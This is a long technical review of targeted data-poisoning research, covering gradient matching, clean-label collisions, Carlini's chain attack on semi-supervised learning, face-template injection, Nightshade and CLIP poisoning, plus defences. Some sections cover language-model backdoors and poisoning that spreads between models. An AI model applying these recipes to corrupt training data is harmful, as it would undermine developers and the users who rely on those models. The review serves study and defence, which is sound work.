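Geiping and colleagues then compared the objectives on networks trained from scratch, again with 1% of the data poisoned. On a ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5%, Bullseye Polytope 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. On a six-layer network, with larger pixel changes, feature collision reached 52.5% and Bullseye Polytope 78.75%. Collision can therefore work on some networks trained from scratch, although its success rate was zero in Huang and colleagues' tests.

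Gradient matching was also fast enough to try on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of them, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255, and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, but they tested only ten target items and trained one network for each. Crafting the poisoned images took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while they estimated that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days.

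The attack was also tested on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its network and training method from the user. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and larger pixel changes, the wrong class came first in one of five runs and was among the top five answers in all of them. The attack was much weaker here than on a network whose design the attacker knows.

### What the common benchmark found

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much such success rates depend on choices the original experiments had not varied. For feature collision, they recreated the end-to-end experiment with 50 crafted images and the same small AlexNet, but chose the classes at random. The attack succeeded 92% of the time. They then changed one condition at a time.

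| Change to the experiment | Success of feature collision |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| The developer randomly flips and crops the training images | 51% |
| The developer starts from a network trained on a different dataset | 16% |
| The attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 levels | 7% |
| The developer's photograph of the target item is a mirror image | 7% |
| Attacker and developer both use a ResNet-18 | 4% |
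| The attacker crafts on AlexNet, but the developer uses a ResNet-18 | 4% |

An attacker could plausibly face any of these changes in practice. The mirror-image result matters especially for physical objects, because a camera rarely takes exactly the same picture twice.

The original objective penalises visible pixel changes but sets no limit on them, and some of the resulting "clean" images did not look clean. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable and an aeroplane that Convex Polytope had covered in noise. A human labeller might well reject such images or label them differently, so part of the 92% comes from images that would not pass inspection.

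In the tests that trained networks from scratch, every attack could change each pixel by at most 8 levels. The attacker could alter 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 250 of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, average of three network designs | Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
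| Gradient matching | 26% | 32% |

Gradient matching was the only method that worked on both datasets, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 varied widely around the average. It succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the design the attacker had used to craft the images, but 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues raised the VGG11 figure to 35% by crafting the images on six networks that covered all three designs. The benchmark doesn't include MetaPoison, so MetaPoison's results can't be compared directly with these.

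Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain, because the attack aims at a representation that does not exist when training begins. With only 25 trials per attack, its lead over gradient matching means little, but 11 successes are too many to dismiss. The attack may have worked because Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class. The VGG16 network fitted almost all of them but classified only 59% of test images correctly, so it may not have learned features good enough to undo the collisions.

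### Recent retests

Xu and colleagues retested gradient matching on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and it still worked. They attacked 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, trying each of the nine wrong classes in turn and poisoning 1% of the data. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. More than half worked on all eight networks trained for each attack, while about a sixth worked on three or fewer.

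As with frozen features, success depended heavily on how consistently clean networks had classified the item during training. The success rate was 47% for the 50 most consistent aeroplanes and 94% for the 50 least consistent. This probably overstates the difference, since clean networks already misclassify some of the least consistent images. But a large gap remained in a smaller test with birds as the destination class, where Xu and colleagues limited the less consistent aeroplanes to those that the finished clean network recognised with more than 98% confidence. The success rate was 91% for these aeroplanes and 47% for the most consistent ones.

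Han and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch with 500 crafted images, as a baseline for their defence. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials with a limit of 8 levels per pixel, 95% with 16 and 100% with 22. The 75% is well above the benchmark's 45% for the same network design, although they ran only 20 trials at each limit. In their tests, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 30% of the time on a VGG16 trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, which supports the benchmark's odd result.

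These recent retests used older network designs, VGG from 2014 and ResNet from 2015. They don't show how well the attacks work on vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

For language models, *Winter Soldier* (2025) provides some evidence that gradient matching can carry over to newer designs. The researchers used it to craft 64 short passages for each secret they wanted a model to learn, and inserted them repeatedly into the training text. They then trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and tested whether prompting them with a secret sequence of random tokens produced a secret response. Because the response depends on that prompt, the attack is closer to a backdoor than to one that makes a model misclassify an unaltered item.

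## How does a chain of unlabelled examples carry a label across?

A chain of examples needs only one label, on an ordinary image at its start, because the training procedure passes that label from each example to the next. Attacks on labelled data, by contrast, require someone to label every crafted image. The idea of chaining examples comes from clustering, which uses no labels.

### Merging two clusters

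Clustering algorithms group similar items. Security analysts use them to sort malware into families by behavior. One common method, single-linkage clustering, starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their nearest members, and stops when every remaining distance between groups is larger than a chosen cutoff.

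Suppose the nearest members of two groups are 10 units apart and the cutoff is 6, so the algorithm keeps the groups separate. An attacker then adds one point halfway between those two members. It lies 5 units from each group, so the algorithm merges it with one group and then merges the result with the other. If the cutoff were 3, three evenly spaced points would have the same effect, since they leave gaps of 2.5. Group size makes no difference, so a single point can merge two groups of a thousand items each.

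*Hiding clusters in adversarial settings* (Dutrisac and Skillicorn, 2008) showed that "only a few carefully chosen records" could subvert even fairly sophisticated clustering algorithms. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) credits Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the idea of bridging two clusters.

Biggio and colleagues automated the attack. Single linkage separates *k* clusters by cutting *k* − 1 links, and the midpoints of those links are the natural places for a bridge. Their attack adds a point at the midpoint where it should do the most damage, then repeats. The attacker knows all the data and the algorithm. In one experiment, they added up to 25 points, or 5% of the data, to a set of 475 malware programs described by six features of their network traffic. In another, they added up to 10 points, or 1%, to 990 images of the handwritten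 digits 0, 1 and 6. The digit clusters had broken down by the time the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, or about two images.

The clusters mostly broke into pieces instead of merging. The malware went from about 9 clusters to between 20 and 25, and the digits went from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed. Almost every digit fragment still contained only one digit. The clusters split because Biggio and colleagues had the algorithm set a new cutoff after each addition, to stay as close as possible to the original grouping. Once a bridge connects two clusters, only a lower cutoff can separate them, and that also splits any cluster whose members are farther apart than the steps of the bridge.

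When the clustering cutoff is fixed in advance, bridge points lead clusters to merge. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by the actions it performs. Each added point had to correspond to working malware, so they took an existing program and added actions typical of the neighbouring cluster, without removing any. Adding 2% to the data reduced 40 clusters to 5, and adding 5% left a single cluster. On a newer collection from five malware families, the attack stalled before everything had merged. Some bridges were too far from the clusters they were meant to connect, possibly because this collection had fewer distinct features to manipulate.

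The intermediate examples also have to stay between the two groups they connect. When Biggio and colleagues gradually altered 100 images of the digit 3 to resemble 6s, the groups of 3s and 6s merged at a moderate level of alteration. With larger changes, some of the 3s separated again because the altered images were too close to the 6s to connect the two groups.

Single linkage is an easy target because it compares clusters only by their nearest members. K-means, which uses averages, is also vulnerable, though Biggio and colleagues thought that algorithms of this kind might be more robust. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* proves that for k-means, moving one item near the boundary can put other, unaltered items in the wrong cluster.

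### From clusters to guessed labels

Carlini's chain attack applies the same idea to semi-supervised learning, in which a model guesses the labels of most of its training images. A developer might have labels for only 40 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The model trains on its confident guesses as if they were real labels, then guesses again. Developers often collect the unlabelled images from the internet and don't inspect them, since careful inspection would take about as much work as labelling them.

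Each image in the chain is a blend of the anchor *x*′ and the target item *x*\*:

*x*(α) = (1 − α)*x*′ + α*x*\*, with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0.25, for instance, each pixel is three parts anchor to one part target. The last image in the series is the unaltered target item.

If the attacker added only that last image, the attack would fail. The images most like it belong to its true class, so the model would guess the true label and gain one more correct example. With the whole path in place, training goes differently:

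1. The model learns the anchor's label, which is correct.
2. Networks usually give similar answers to images that differ only slightly, and developers reinforce this by training on randomly altered copies. The model therefore gives the first blend the anchor's label, with growing confidence.
3. Once the model is confident enough, it trains on that blend as an example of the destination class. One of the methods Carlini attacked, UDA, sets this threshold at 95%.
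4. The next blend now has a close neighbour with the destination label, and the process repeats until it reaches the target item.

Carlini saved the model's predictions throughout one training run and saw the label spread along the chain in order. At first the model gave every blend a 10% chance of belonging to the destination class, as expected with ten classes. It assigned the anchor to that class after about ten passes through the data, then the nearest blends, and finally the target item after about 80. The boundary had stretched to enclose the chain, and the model was as accurate on ordinary images as an unpoisoned one.

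### How often the label reaches the end

Carlini tested three semi-supervised methods, MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, on up to three image datasets each. Across the eight combinations of method and dataset, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs when the blends made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data (50 images for CIFAR-10), 81% at 0.2% and 91% at 0.5%.

Each combination had only eight runs at each poison fraction, because training is slow. One FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10, which has larger images. Five successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 90%, so small differences between methods or datasets mean little. The averages are more reliable, though the runs were not fully independent because they reused the same image pairs.

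A larger experiment paired 40 anchors with 40 target items and trained a model for each of the 1,600 pairs. To save time, Carlini used half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training, which lowered the success rate to 51%. Some anchors worked with almost any target item and others with hardly any. Success also depended on the destination class, with rates of about 85% for some classes, such as "bird" and "cat", but only 25% for "horse". Carlini could not explain the differences between images, and could find out which anchors worked only by training a model.

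The spacing of the blends also affects the result. Carlini tried eleven spacings, using FixMatch with 40 labels. The table lists five of them and how many blends each formula would place at either end of a 50-image path.

| Density of blends along the path | Blends in the first tenth | Blends in the last tenth | Successes at 0.1% | Successes at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − α | 7 | 3 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
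| 1 − α | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| α | 0 or 1 | 9 or 10 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| (1 − α)² | 13 or 14 | almost none | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

With the last of these, the label usually stopped about nine-tenths of the way to the target item. When the blends were sparse near the anchor, the label tended to stall there, but it reached the target whenever it passed α = 0.25. The best distribution put three times as many blends near the anchor as near the target. With five times as many images, the choice of distribution mattered much less.

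Researchers have studied the same process for a useful purpose. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) examines classifiers that label a slightly unfamiliar set of data, retrain on their own labels, and move on to a less familiar set. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) warns that the guessed labels can become much worse when consecutive sets differ too much, which is also how a badly spaced chain fails. (The number of examples that such a gradual shift needs is a separate calculation.)

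### Better methods, more labels and other paths

The methods that learn most from unlabelled data were also the easiest to attack. With 250 labels and 0.2% of the unlabelled data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three recent methods but rarely against four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini weakened the recent methods to between 70% and 80% accuracy, by using smaller models and less training, the attack succeeded less often against them too. This supports Carlini's explanation that a better method learns more from each unlabelled image, including the poisoned ones. Carlini acknowledges that developing the attack on the recent methods might have tailored it to them, but thinks this unlikely for such a simple attack.

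More labels offered some protection, since they leave the model fewer to infer. On CIFAR-10, going from 40 labels to 4,000 reduced the attack's successful runs from five of eight to one against MixMatch, and from five to two against UDA. Against FixMatch, the attack succeeded in seven of eight runs with either number of labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the extra labels had little effect on any of the three methods.

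The attack above requires knowing at least one of the developer's labelled images. To attack without one, Carlini started from an unlabelled image of the destination class. The model gave both ends of the path the same label, but it was often the label of a third class. This happened when a blend in the middle passed the confidence threshold first and its label spread in both directions. Carlini added paths from the starting image to other images to make its correct label more likely to be the one that spread. With 1% of the data poisoned, half of these attacks gave the target the intended label, and all of them made the model misclassify it.

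Pixel blends look odd, so a person skimming the data might discard them. Carlini made more natural-looking paths with an image generator that gradually turns one picture into another, and these succeeded in nine runs out of ten at a poison fraction of 1%. If the developer starts from a trained model that the attacker also has, the attacker can make the path much shorter by altering the target item just enough for that model to put it in the destination class, then using the altered copy as the anchor. This worked in eight runs out of ten at a poison fraction of 0.1%.

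Splitting the same number of images among several paths was always worse than using them all on one. Adding a feature-collision image to the labelled data didn't help either. Some chains got stuck partway, and Carlini could not explain why. Late in training, the guessed labels stopped changing.

### Finding the chain during training

Pixel blends are easy to find automatically, because any three of them lie on a straight line in pixel space. A search for such triples took less than ten minutes. This search would miss paths made with an image generator, so Carlini also tried grouping similar images and discarding the largest cluster. That removed the planted images, but an attacker could probably defeat the grouping by shifting the images slightly or changing their colours, since it relies on pixel distances.

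Carlini's main defence monitors how the model's predictions change during training. An ordinary image's label depends on many other images, while a blend's label depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain. The developer records these predictions for every unlabelled image after each pass through the data. For each pair of images, they compare the changes in the first image's predictions with the changes in the second image's predictions one pass later, and add up the squared differences. A small total suggests that the second image's predictions were following the first's. Each image's score is the average total for the five images it follows most closely.

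In a typical run, ordinary images scored about 0.02 on average, and every planted image scored below 0.0002. When the attack had worked, the defence separated the two groups perfectly. When the attack had failed, the defence still found every planted image but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of each other, so a developer loses little by removing them. The developer then has to train again on the cleaned data, which doubles the amount of training. Carlini expected that future attacks would probably defeat this defence.

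Several later attacks on unlabelled data plant backdoors instead. They face the same problem, since an unlabelled image helps the attacker only if the model guesses the label the attacker wants. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) found that one earlier backdoor attack failed for this reason, and recommends using images that already belong to the destination class. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) blended images of two classes and predicts that weak blends will mostly keep their true label. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an attack that overcame the problem and succeeded 97% of the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned, though only on inputs that contain a trigger.

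### A face template that updates itself

Some face-recognition systems keep learning after the owner has set them up. They store samples of the owner's face as a template, accept a new face if its features are close enough to the template, and may then add the accepted sample to it. This helps them recognise the owner as they age or grow a beard, but the system is then training on samples it labelled itself.

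In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) designed an attack on this process. The attacker, who has one photograph of the owner, wears glasses printed with a colour pattern that makes the network's features for the attacker's face resemble the owner's. The first pair must disguise the attacker well enough for the system to accept the sample. The accepted sample extends the template slightly towards the attacker's real face, so the next pair can disguise the attacker less. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses and still accepts the owner as usual.

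Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of people by drawing the glasses onto photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised photographs. When the attacker knew the feature network, between 71% and 100% of attacks succeeded within ten injected samples, depending on the network and how the system compared faces.

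The speed of the attack depended heavily on how the system compared faces. When the system used a network called FaceNet and compared a new face with the average of the stored samples, the attack succeeded 1% of the time after one injection, 9% after three and 77% after ten. Another version compared the new face with the nearest stored sample, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time after one injection and 93% after three. The nearest-sample rule has the same weakness as single-linkage clustering, because one well-placed sample is enough to extend the accepted region.

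When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, only about 15% of attacks succeeded. More injections would hardly have helped, because for about 85% of pairs the glasses never produced a sample that the system accepted. Even the 15% figure somewhat overstates the attacker's success, since Lovisotto and colleagues still used the system under attack to tune the choice of glasses.

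Lovisotto and colleagues' countermeasure compares the directions of successive updates. A chain of injected samples keeps pulling the template towards one particular face, whereas genuine updates vary more. The system draws a line in feature space from the template's average to each new sample, and raises an alarm if the lines for two consecutive samples point in nearly the same direction. They set the alarm so that it stopped genuine updates as often as it missed injected ones. Both error rates were between 5% and 8% over all the kinds of genuine change they tested, but rose to between 11% and 15% for owners wearing glasses or sunglasses, which also shift the features in a consistent direction.

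The alarm caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection. At that point, the version that compares faces with the average still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs. But the alarm needs two samples, so it can come too late for the nearest-sample version, where one injection was often enough. The tests also used unbroken runs of injected samples, so an attacker who waited for the owner to log in between injections might be harder to catch.

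### Models that label their own training data today

Carlini expected other kinds of training on unlabelled data to be similarly vulnerable. Language models are an obvious case to test, because developers increasingly train them on answers from the same model or another one. Recent experiments show that errors in such answers can reinforce themselves and that some traits pass from one model to another. None of these experiments tested whether a label spreads along a graded series of examples planted between two concepts.

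The closest harmless counterpart is *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which trains language models on their own answers to progressively harder questions. Over three rounds, the answers became more accurate even as the selected questions became harder. Correct labels can therefore spread from easy cases to harder ones, but the researchers were trying to keep errors out and chose the answers the model was most certain of.

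Without such safeguards, accuracy can fall quickly. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), when a model produced labels directly for one task, the share that were correct fell from 87.1% to 54.9% as the problems grew larger. When the model instead built its labels from smaller pieces and filtered them, more than 96% were correct in every round.

An error can also reinforce itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when the most common answer is wrong, each round of training increases its majority in the next. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) added harmful requests to the questions and found that training generally reinforced the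 model's existing tendency to refuse them or comply. Rewarding the majority answer resembles turning a confident guess into a training label, but there is no chain of examples leading the model from one answer to another.

Image models that keep adapting after deployment are closer to the face-recognition case. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies attackers who poison the inputs such a model adapts to, but who have access only to the original model and some of those inputs.

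Other studies follow a trait through a series of models instead of a series of examples. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a trait such as an obsession with cats writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on that text sometimes acquires the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) repeated this over several generations and found that a trait that reached the first student usually weakened slowly but did not disappear. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Needing either a shared base model or LoRA would limit an attacker who can't choose the developer's model or training method.

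*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that language models trained on ordinary poisoned data rarely reproduced the planted content in the text they generated for training other models, even when that content made up 40% of their own training data. So the researchers had to design an attack specifically to make it spread. For image generators, *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) found that a logo planted in one model also appeared in the pictures of a second model trained on the first one's output.

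## Can an entire visual concept be relabelled?

To relabel a whole concept rather than a single photograph, an attacker has to change the model's answers to pictures of that concept that don't exist yet, without making its other answers worse. Researchers approached this in stages, beginning with groups of similar inputs.

### Poisoning a group

Subpopulation poisoning aims to cause errors throughout a group of similar inputs but not elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues mostly did this with wrong labels. The attacker trains a network on data like the developer's and sorts its representations into clusters, usually 100 of them. The attacker then adds examples from one cluster to the training data, all with the same wrong label. A cluster occupies its own region of feature space, so a network can learn a new answer there and mostly keep its old answers elsewhere. Clustering by raw pixels works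 less well. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error rate in the five worst-hit groups by an average of 18.7 percentage points, compared with 32.7 points for clustering by the network's last layer.

These attacks added about one mislabelled example for each training example the group already had. At the same ratio, error rates rose more in a larger network that the developer retrained in full, by an average of 61.6 points in the five worst-hit groups. In one group, 126 mislabelled images raised the error rate by 74 points, although the developer had 25,000 clean images. The error rate outside the attacked groups rose by only about 1.3 points. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more group-specific boundaries. The figures for attacked groups come from the worst-hit ones, so an attack on a randomly chosen group would usually do less damage.

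They also proved that no automatic defence can stop some attacks of this kind. Suppose *n* training examples come from *k* separate groups, and the learner decides each group's label from that group's examples alone. The smallest group then has at most *n*/*k* examples, and an attacker who adds that many mislabelled ones can leave the learner unable to tell which set is genuine. With 50,000 examples and 500 groups, 100 additions would be enough. Real networks don't decide entirely group by group, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy, even with two mislabelled examples for each genuine one. A person with carefully annotated test data for the right group could still notice the attack.

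### Why some groups move more easily

The damage varied widely between groups. In one of the networks, which classified faces by gender, poisoning cut accuracy from 100% to 60% for people aged 60 or over in the dataset's Latino and Middle Eastern category. For white people aged 30 to 45, accuracy fell by 15.2 points.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied what causes such differences in linear support vector machines. They measured a group's difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the model misclassify half the group, divided by the number of clean examples. Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily. Difficulty varied much more when the classes were well separated, ranging in one such dataset from just over 5% to almost 36%.

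A group's size did not predict how difficult it was to relabel, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group. The best predictor was how much relabelling the group would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data. Rose and colleagues measured this by looking for a model that misclassified at least half the group but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible, then comparing its loss on the clean data with the original model's. When the difference was small, the attack needed few examples. Two groups equally close to the boundary can differ in difficulty, because relabelling a group at the edge of its class changes few neighbouring predictions, while relabelling one surrounded by confidently classified examples changes many.

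Such differences can be hard to guess from a description of the group. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs, using census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. But the group whose relationship status was listed as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 2%, while the group listed as "not in family" had a difficulty of 7%. Rose and colleagues tested only linear models, though they expect the same reasoning to apply to deep networks whose features preserve the relevant distances.

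### Moving an object or a species with correct labels

Clean-label attacks work less well on groups of images than on single images. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 30 photographs at once. On average, the poisoned networks misclassified 13.4% of them when all 30 came from one cluster and 7.2% when they were random members of a class.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, wanted a network to misclassify a particular car from any angle. Gradient matching based on one photograph worked only from similar angles. They therefore gave the attacker ten photographs and changed the objective. Ordinary gradient matching aligns only the direction of the gradients. A network already classifies the correctly labelled images well, so their gradients are small and may push in the right direction too weakly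 to matter. Chen and colleagues instead minimised

‖*g* − *a*‖² (1 − cos γ),

where *g* is the gradient from the crafted images, *a* is the gradient that would move the car into the destination class, and γ is the angle between them. The first factor makes the lengths match as well as the directions.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 20 cars, each with about 100 photographs from all sides, and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. Across four network designs, an average of 83% of the unseen photographs were assigned to the destination class, compared with 64% for ordinary gradient matching and at most 1.1% without poisoning. The attack also transferred to newer designs, though less reliably. When the poisoned images were crafted on VGG11, an older network, the success rate was 61% on LeViT-384, which has attention layers, and 41% on the vision transformer Swin V2. In a separate test on a 100-class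 subset of ImageNet, the researchers photographed five other objects in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting, and the attack succeeded 55% of the time.

They then replaced the car with a species of bird. The attacker had 20 photographs of the species, and the networks put between 51% and 71% of the remaining photographs in the destination class. This is close to moving a concept with correctly labelled images, since the photographs show many different birds. But members of one species look much alike, and the attack on the species weakened more than the attack on the car when the attacker had fewer poisoned images. The attacker could also change each pixel of the crafted images by up to 16 levels, twice the limit in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark.

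### How Nightshade changes what a word produces

Shan and colleagues used Nightshade to attack text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures. Many such models, including Stable Diffusion, use an encoder to compress each picture into a shorter list of numbers, and learn to produce such lists from captions. If a picture looks like a dog to a person but its list resembles that of a cat picture, the model learns from it as though it showed a cat.

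To make the word "dog" produce cats, the attacker works in three steps:

1. Collect photographs of dogs with captions that mention dogs, choosing captions whose text representation is close to that of the word "dog".
2. Have an image generator draw typical pictures of cats. These are the anchor examples.
3. Alter each dog photograph *x* by a small change δ that minimises the distance between *f*(*x* + δ) and *f*(*a*), where *a* is one of the cat pictures. A limit on the visible change keeps the photograph looking like a dog.

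The attacker uses one destination concept and typical examples of it so that all the altered pictures push the model in a similar direction. If some pictures had cat features and others had car features, their effects would partly cancel out.

The third step is almost the same calculation as feature collision, but the outcome is reversed because the model generates pictures from words instead of labelling pictures. In Shafahi and colleagues' attack, training on a frog photograph with the features of an aeroplane made a classifier label the aeroplane as a frog. Similarly, a dog photograph with the features of a cat would make a classifier label cats as dogs. A generator trained on such photographs instead draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

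Nightshade also has to work for every prompt about dogs, whereas a collision has to move only one item. Nightshade therefore uses many captions and typical anchors rather than copying the representation of a single target.

A single collision failed when the developer retrained every layer, because the early layers learned to ignore the altered pixels. Stable Diffusion's developers normally keep the encoder fixed while they train the rest of the model, so the encoder can't learn to ignore them. This may explain part of Nightshade's success, but not all of it, because the attack also worked on DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly and has no such encoder.

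*Shadowcast* (2024) uses a method closer to the original collision to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers had a model describe pictures of the destination concept, then had a language model rewrite the descriptions to emphasise that concept. They then altered the pictures to give them the features of the source concept. A model trained on the altered pictures and rewritten descriptions describes ordinary pictures of the source concept as if they showed the destination. One of the attacks made a model present junk food as healthy.

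### How many pictures are enough for one word

Shan and colleagues first tried the simple version of the attack, using openly mislabelled pairs. They trained a model from scratch on data with about 2,260 clean examples per concept. With 500 mislabelled pairs, an automatic classifier judged the attack successful 77% of the time, and human viewers 82%. They then attacked larger public models already trained on about 986,000 related examples per concept. The attack succeeded about 85% of the time with 750 pairs and more than 90% with 1,000.

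More than 400 times as many clean examples made surprisingly little difference. One likely reason is that the larger models had finished their main training before the attack. Shan and colleagues added the poisoned pairs in a further round of training, alongside a new set of clean pairs much smaller than the original training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 750 pairs would have had the same effect if mixed into the original data.

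Nightshade's attack needed fewer altered pictures than mislabelled ones. Fifty altered pictures had a clear effect, about 100 were enough to make Stable Diffusion XL draw the destination concept, and 200 succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is probably because the anchors are typical, while ordinary mislabelled pictures vary much more. Pictures crafted with one model also worked on others more than 70% of the time.

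Shan and colleagues also found that the number needed grew in proportion to the clean data about the concept, at roughly 2% of it. (Two per cent of 986,000 would be nearly 20,000 pictures, so this figure can only refer to the clean data in the same round of training.)

Rare concepts were easier to attack, and most concepts are rare even in a very large dataset. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or about 240,000. Counting only the captions that name a concept can make it look rarer than it is, because pictures captioned "puppy" also teach a model what dogs look like. Shan and colleagues found that a count including such related captions was a better guide to a concept's vulnerability than a count of the name alone.

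### Spread to related words

An attack on "dog" also affects prompts for "puppy" and "wolf". The model represents these words similarly, so changing what it draws for one changes what it draws for the others. When Shan and colleagues used 100 poisoned pictures, the attack worked about 75% of the time on the words closest to the attacked one, but only about 5% of the time on distant words. The attack also affected related terms that weren't synonyms, so poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist.

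Poisoning that spreads to related prompts helps an attacker who wants to damage a whole topic, because a developer can't fix the model by blocking one word, but it hinders an attacker who wants to change one word unnoticed. Wu, Yu and colleagues, in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, used poisoning to make harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produce unsafe pictures. The effect spread to prompts they had not targeted, which made the attack easier to notice. When Shan and colleagues poisoned several hundred concepts in one model, the combined attacks made its pictures worse in general.

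### Redirecting one class to another in image-text encoders

CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images, and training puts matching captions and pictures close together in a shared feature space. A search engine can find pictures by looking for those nearest to a written query. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tried to make queries about sheep return pictures of aeroplanes. They fine-tuned a trained CLIP model on data that included 125 mismatched pairs, 0.08% of the total, made by matching 25 aeroplane photographs with captions about sheep.

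On captions and photographs outside the model's training data, an aeroplane appeared among the first five results for 86% of the sheep queries, compared with about 1% in the original CLIP. But an aeroplane came first for only 28% of the queries, so the attack added a strong link to aeroplanes without reliably ranking them first. The results were weaker on COCO, a larger dataset. Queries about boats returned a dog among the first ten results 52% of the time, even though the poison fraction was three times as high.

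Yang and colleagues also trained one encoder at a time to see which one made the link. For the sheep queries, an aeroplane appeared in the first ten results 92% of the time when only the image encoder could change, 91% when only the text encoder could, and 94% when both could. An attacker can therefore shift either the image embeddings or the text embeddings, with much the same result.

They then repeated the attack for every pair among 20 classes. It worked for most pairs, but redirecting queries to pictures of people was noticeably harder. Many photographs under other labels also contained people, such as a man with a laptop in the screen category, so the model had seen far more correct examples of people than were labelled as such. Clean examples can protect a concept even when they have a different label, as with related captions in Nightshade.

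Mismatched pairs are also easy to find. Yang and colleagues used a separate CLIP model to discard pairs whose caption and picture embeddings were far apart, which removed the effect. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data also worked. After 50 steps, aeroplanes appeared in the first ten results for 3% of the sheep queries, down from 94%.

Yang and colleagues started from a trained model, so their results don't show what would happen in a full training run. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tests this, but with a smaller goal. The researchers trained an image-text encoder from scratch on about 400 million pairs, with 1,000 of the pictures replaced and all the captions unchanged. The encoder gave one chosen picture the wrong class in 60% of the attacks. Redirecting every query about sheep would require a much broader change.

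### Removing the alterations

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a tool for artists whose pictures developers use without permission. They argued that it would still help artists if developers learned to detect the altered pictures, because a developer who discards them is no longer training on the artist's work, which is what the artist wanted.

This reply fails if the developer can clean the pictures instead. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, with no false alarms on clean ones, and then removed the alterations. Nightshade is public, so the researchers could produce as many altered pictures as they needed to train a network. The network reconstructs the alteration in a picture and ignores what the picture shows. If the reconstruction contains enough information to indicate a real alteration, the system subtracts the reconstruction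 from the picture.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, studied why the alterations are so easy to find. Unlike random noise, Nightshade's alterations are regular and closely follow the content of the picture. Some artists also use Glaze, a related tool that disguises their style, but applying both tools to one picture made the alterations easier to detect.

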